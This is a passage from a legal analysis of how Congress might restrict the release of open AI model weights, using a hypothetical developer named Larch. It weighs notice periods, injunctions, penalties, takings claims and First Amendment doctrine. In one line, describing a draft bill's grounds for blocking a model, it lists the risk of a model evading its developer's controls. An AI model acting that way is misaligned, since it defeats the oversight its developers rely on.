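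Congress could borrow time limits from *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), a case about customs officers seizing obscene pictures. The Supreme Court gave the government 14 days to go to court and the trial court 60 days to decide. In the redraft, Larch would give 30 days' notice before uploading, and the government would test the model during that time. To stop the release, a named senior official would have to designate those particular weights in a signed document and file suit within 14 days. If the official missed the deadline, Larch could publish.

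The whole process could take 104 days, or about three and a half months. A judge might think this is too long, since a developer who wins would still have lost that time in a fast-moving business. But if open models trail closed ones by four to eight months, a 104-day hold would provide much of the delay that a permanent ban could. Congress could shorten the wait by letting developers submit a nearly finished model for testing.

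### What the developer has to know

The copied Act's crime of disclosing weights with intent to injure the country would almost never apply to Larch. Under the reason-to-believe version, a court that followed Judge Warren could convict Larch on the basis of its own safety report, but a court that followed *Gorin* could find that the provision doesn't cover most developers.

In 1999 Congress passed a narrower law on weapons instruction, section 842(p) of the federal criminal code, which covers explosives and weapons of mass destruction. The Fourth Circuit's *Arthur* decision upheld the part about teaching a person who plans a crime. Another part forbids distributing such information more widely, but only with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence. These strict mental-state requirements make the law relatively likely to survive a court challenge, but useless against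 an open release like Larch's.

The redraft avoids the difficulty by redefining the crime as knowingly uploading weights that the government had designated or knowingly skipping the notice period. A jury would decide whether Larch had received the letter or knew about the notice rule, which is much easier than deciding what Larch should have believed about strangers. The redraft also gives developers fair warning.

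The drawback is that people who defy a court order usually cannot defend themselves by arguing that the order was unconstitutional. In *Walker v. Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld the punishment of people who had ignored an injunction against a 1963 civil rights march in Birmingham, Alabama. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), it reversed a conviction for joining the same march without a permit, because the permit law gave officials too much discretion. Larch could therefore ignore an official's letter and challenge it later, at some risk, but it would have to obey a judge's order while it appealed, so the redraft should guarantee a fast appeal.

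### The power to stop a release

The injunction clause copied from section 2280 would set no standard of proof, and Larch would object that it is far from the "express and appropriately limited" authorization that Justice White described. The government could cite Judge Warren, who accepted section 2280 as written. The 2026 bills contain better templates, though they differ on which side should bear the burden of persuasion.

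The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model without first going to court. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary would have to make a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. The bill defines deployment to include making a model available to others for copying, so these orders could stop an open release. The administration's voluntary review, by contrast, apparently excludes open-weight models, as MacCarthy notes.

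This is much better than the copied Act, because the orders expire and the government bears the burden of proof. If weights are speech, though, it probably doesn't satisfy *Freedman*, because an order could silence Larch for 45 days before any judge saw it, and Larch would have to bring the challenge.

The bill also defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk has to be close but the catastrophe does not. A model that might help someone make a pathogen three years from now arguably poses a present risk. That definition is sensible policy for biology, where harm takes time, but it does not meet Justice Stewart's standard of immediate damage, and Congress cannot weaken the First Amendment by defining "imminent" more broadly.

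Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would make the government go to court before blocking a model. Politico published the draft on October 16, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A judge in Washington, D.C., would make the decision, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

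Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains why safety advocates disliked Anthropic's draft AI bill. The Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case, whatever the independent evaluators had found. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would revise the draft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs as saying that the draft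 didn't include everything the company would like to see in law.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in making such orders difficult, particularly after June, when Commerce shut down two of its models by letter. But some provisions that angered the critics would help the law survive if weights are speech. *Freedman* requires the government to go to court and prove its case, and a judge who simply deferred to Commerce would not satisfy that requirement. Calvin's objection is also right, and Congress could fix the problem without constitutional risk by telling the court to weigh both harms.

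The larger problem for open weights is that a developer can upload them within hours, while a lawsuit takes weeks. A bill like Anthropic's therefore works only if the government learns of the release beforehand and can delay it until the judge rules. The redraft's notice period would let the government do both.

The redraft would also set a higher threshold of harm for a ban on publication than either bill does, requiring clear and convincing evidence that publishing these weights would materially increase people's ability to kill thousands. Courts usually call an injury irreparable when money cannot make up for it, and money could mostly make up for a $1 billion property loss. Fifty deaths is far below the tens of thousands in Volokh's exception, and ordinary chemistry books might help someone cause that many. Larch's lawyers and experts with clearances would see the secret evidence, and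 the judge would appoint independent experts, as the ACLU asked Warren to do.

This is still a lower standard than Justice Stewart's, which required that disclosure "surely" cause harm. The government would have to prove that publication is dangerous, but not that it would cause deaths. The Supreme Court has never decided whether Congress can make that proof sufficient by statute.

### Penalties and compensation

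Judges are stricter about vague laws that carry long prison terms, because fear of prison leads people to avoid even lawful conduct. The threat of ten years in prison for misjudging what one had "reason to believe" would discourage many harmless releases. The $50,000 fine would be trivial for a company that had spent $100 million on training. The government could defend the prison terms as proportionate to the danger, and more easily when someone deliberately defies a designation.

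Under the FRONTIER Act, violating an emergency order would carry a fine of up to $10 million per day, and a willful violation would also be a crime. Daily fines suit a company that can switch its model off, but they are a poor fit for published weights because Larch could never retrieve the copies. If each day counted as a new violation, Larch could owe up to $3.65 billion a year indefinitely, which would give it a reasonable claim under the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines. The redraft would treat an upload as a single violation, with a fine tied to the cost of training and prison only for knowing violations.

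Larch might also argue that the government had taken its property and owed it compensation under the Fifth Amendment. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose, so weights that a company has kept private probably can too. The government's best answer is *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), in which traders lost the right to sell eagle feathers they already owned. The Court found no taking because the traders could still keep the feathers and use them in other ways. Larch could likewise keep its model and sell access to it.

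That answer works for a ban on publication alone, but much less well for the copied Act, under which Larch might not even be able to let its own staff use the model. The redraft would let the developer keep the weights and use them commercially behind reasonable security. It would also let the developer claim compensation and set a deadline for the government to reply.

The claim would probably be worth little in practice. The Invention Secrecy Act provides for compensation, but the House Committee on Government Operations called that right "more illusory than real". Inventors had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, and the department had denied ten of them. The department argued that an inventor whose only possible customer was the government lost nothing if the government didn't buy. Larch would have similar difficulty showing a loss, since it planned to give the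 weights away.

### How the restriction would end

The copied release clause has no deadline, and officials would not have to justify keeping weights secret. The government would point to its duty of continuous review, but such a duty can mean little in practice, as the history of invention secrecy shows. After President Truman declared a national emergency in December 1950, a temporary provision let secrecy orders continue without review until the emergency ended. They continued on those terms until March 1979, the month of Warren's injunction. The Air Force declassified some radar-absorbing tiles in 1970, but the secrecy order on the patent application stayed in force until 1975.

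In the redraft, a designation would expire after six months unless the government went back to the judge with new test results. It would end sooner if someone else published weights of about the same ability. By then, the order against Larch would no longer be keeping the capability from anyone, and a court would have trouble upholding it even without the expiry rule. A foreign company could therefore free every American developer by publishing one model, and supporters of secrecy could object to this and argue that the rule rewards leaks.

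The two versions compare as follows.

| Clause | Copied Act | Main challenge | Redraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | All weights "concerning" weapons | Vague, overbroad, based on subject | Computing power triggers testing; measured capability decides |
| Start of secrecy | Automatic, at training | Prior restraint that no official decided on | 30 days' notice, then written designation and lawsuit within 14 days |
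| Mental state | Intent, or reason to believe | Vague; punishes careful testing | Knowingly ignoring a designation or the notice rule |
| Injunction | For any violation, with no stated standard | Prior restraint | Government proves grave danger to a judge within 60 days |
| Penalty | Up to life, or ten years and $50,000 | Discourages lawful releases | Prison only for knowing violations; fine tied to training cost |
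| Compensation | No clear right | Taking of property | Private use allowed, plus a claim with a deadline |
| Release from control | When officials see no "undue risk" | Secrecy without end | Expires in six months, or when similar weights are public |

### How far judges defer on security

The government would ask the court to defer to Congress on how dangerous models are. One good precedent for this is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court gave considerable weight to Congress's finding that any help to foreign terrorist groups, even peaceful training, supports their violence. The Court wrote that in matters of national security the government need not "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle" before judges give weight to its conclusions. This would help the government defend a secrecy statute for weights, because it cannot yet prove that any model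 has helped anyone make a pathogen.

But the law in *Holder* applied only to people who worked with a listed group or under its direction. Anyone could still write in the group's favor independently. Chief Justice John Roberts added that the Court was not suggesting that a ban on independent speech would be constitutional, even if the speech benefited terrorists. If posting weights is speech, Larch's release would be independent in this sense.

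*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is more recent and favors the government about as strongly. Congress had told TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American companies that distributed and hosted it. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It used intermediate scrutiny because Congress's concern about China collecting users' data had nothing to do with what anyone said. It deferred substantially to Congress's predictions about what China might do with the data.

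The law did not ban any publication. People could post the same videos elsewhere, and TikTok could continue under a new owner. The harm came from information the app collected about its users, whereas the fear about Larch's model is partly about information users would get from it. The Court also emphasized that its ruling was narrow, and it did not rely on the classified evidence the government had filed.

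Congress could draw on both cases by holding hearings and writing detailed findings into the statute. Judges would probably accept a finding that some models could help people make pandemic viruses. They would have less reason to defer on whether Larch's model is one of them, because that question is about a single product and testing can answer it.

### If weights are speech, partly speech or not speech

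If courts accept the argument in Lawfare that language models are "pure speech" and that restrictions on them deserve strict scrutiny, a weights statute copied from the Atomic Energy Act would probably fail at the first serious challenge. It would restrict weights by subject before anyone had decided that they were dangerous, and *Progressive* would be almost the only decision supporting it.

The redraft would have a decent chance of surviving a free-speech challenge to the whole law, because *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) requires the challenger to show that a law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. But each order forbidding publication would still have to be constitutional, and the government would probably lose against Larch on the present evidence about biology. The law would then work mainly as a system of notice and testing, and the government could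 seldom use its power to forbid publication.

If weights are partly speech, the copied Act would still probably lose. It restricts far more than it needs to, and because it defines secret information by subject, a court might apply strict scrutiny instead of intermediate. The redraft would probably survive, and the government could expect to win some cases under it, most easily over a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks by itself. The redraft might not need all of *Freedman*'s safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court did not require them for a permit system that had nothing to do with the content of speech. Trial courts have also been fairly tolerant of export controls on software. In 2008 an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear reactor simulation software argued that code is speech, but a federal judge in Arizona refused to dismiss the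 indictment.

If Rozenshtein is right that weights are mainly instructions to a machine, both versions would probably survive a First Amendment challenge to their limits on releasing weights. The redraft would have few other legal weaknesses. The copied Act could still be challenged as vague, and Larch could still demand payment for its property.

Even then, Congress would also have to be careful about copying the Atomic Energy Act's phrase "involving or incorporating". Zhang and Henderson focus on models and their outputs, but in a weights law the phrase might also cover a research paper explaining how Larch's model solves a problem in virology. A paper is speech whether or not weights are, so to stop its publication the government would have to meet the same standard it had to meet against The Progressive.
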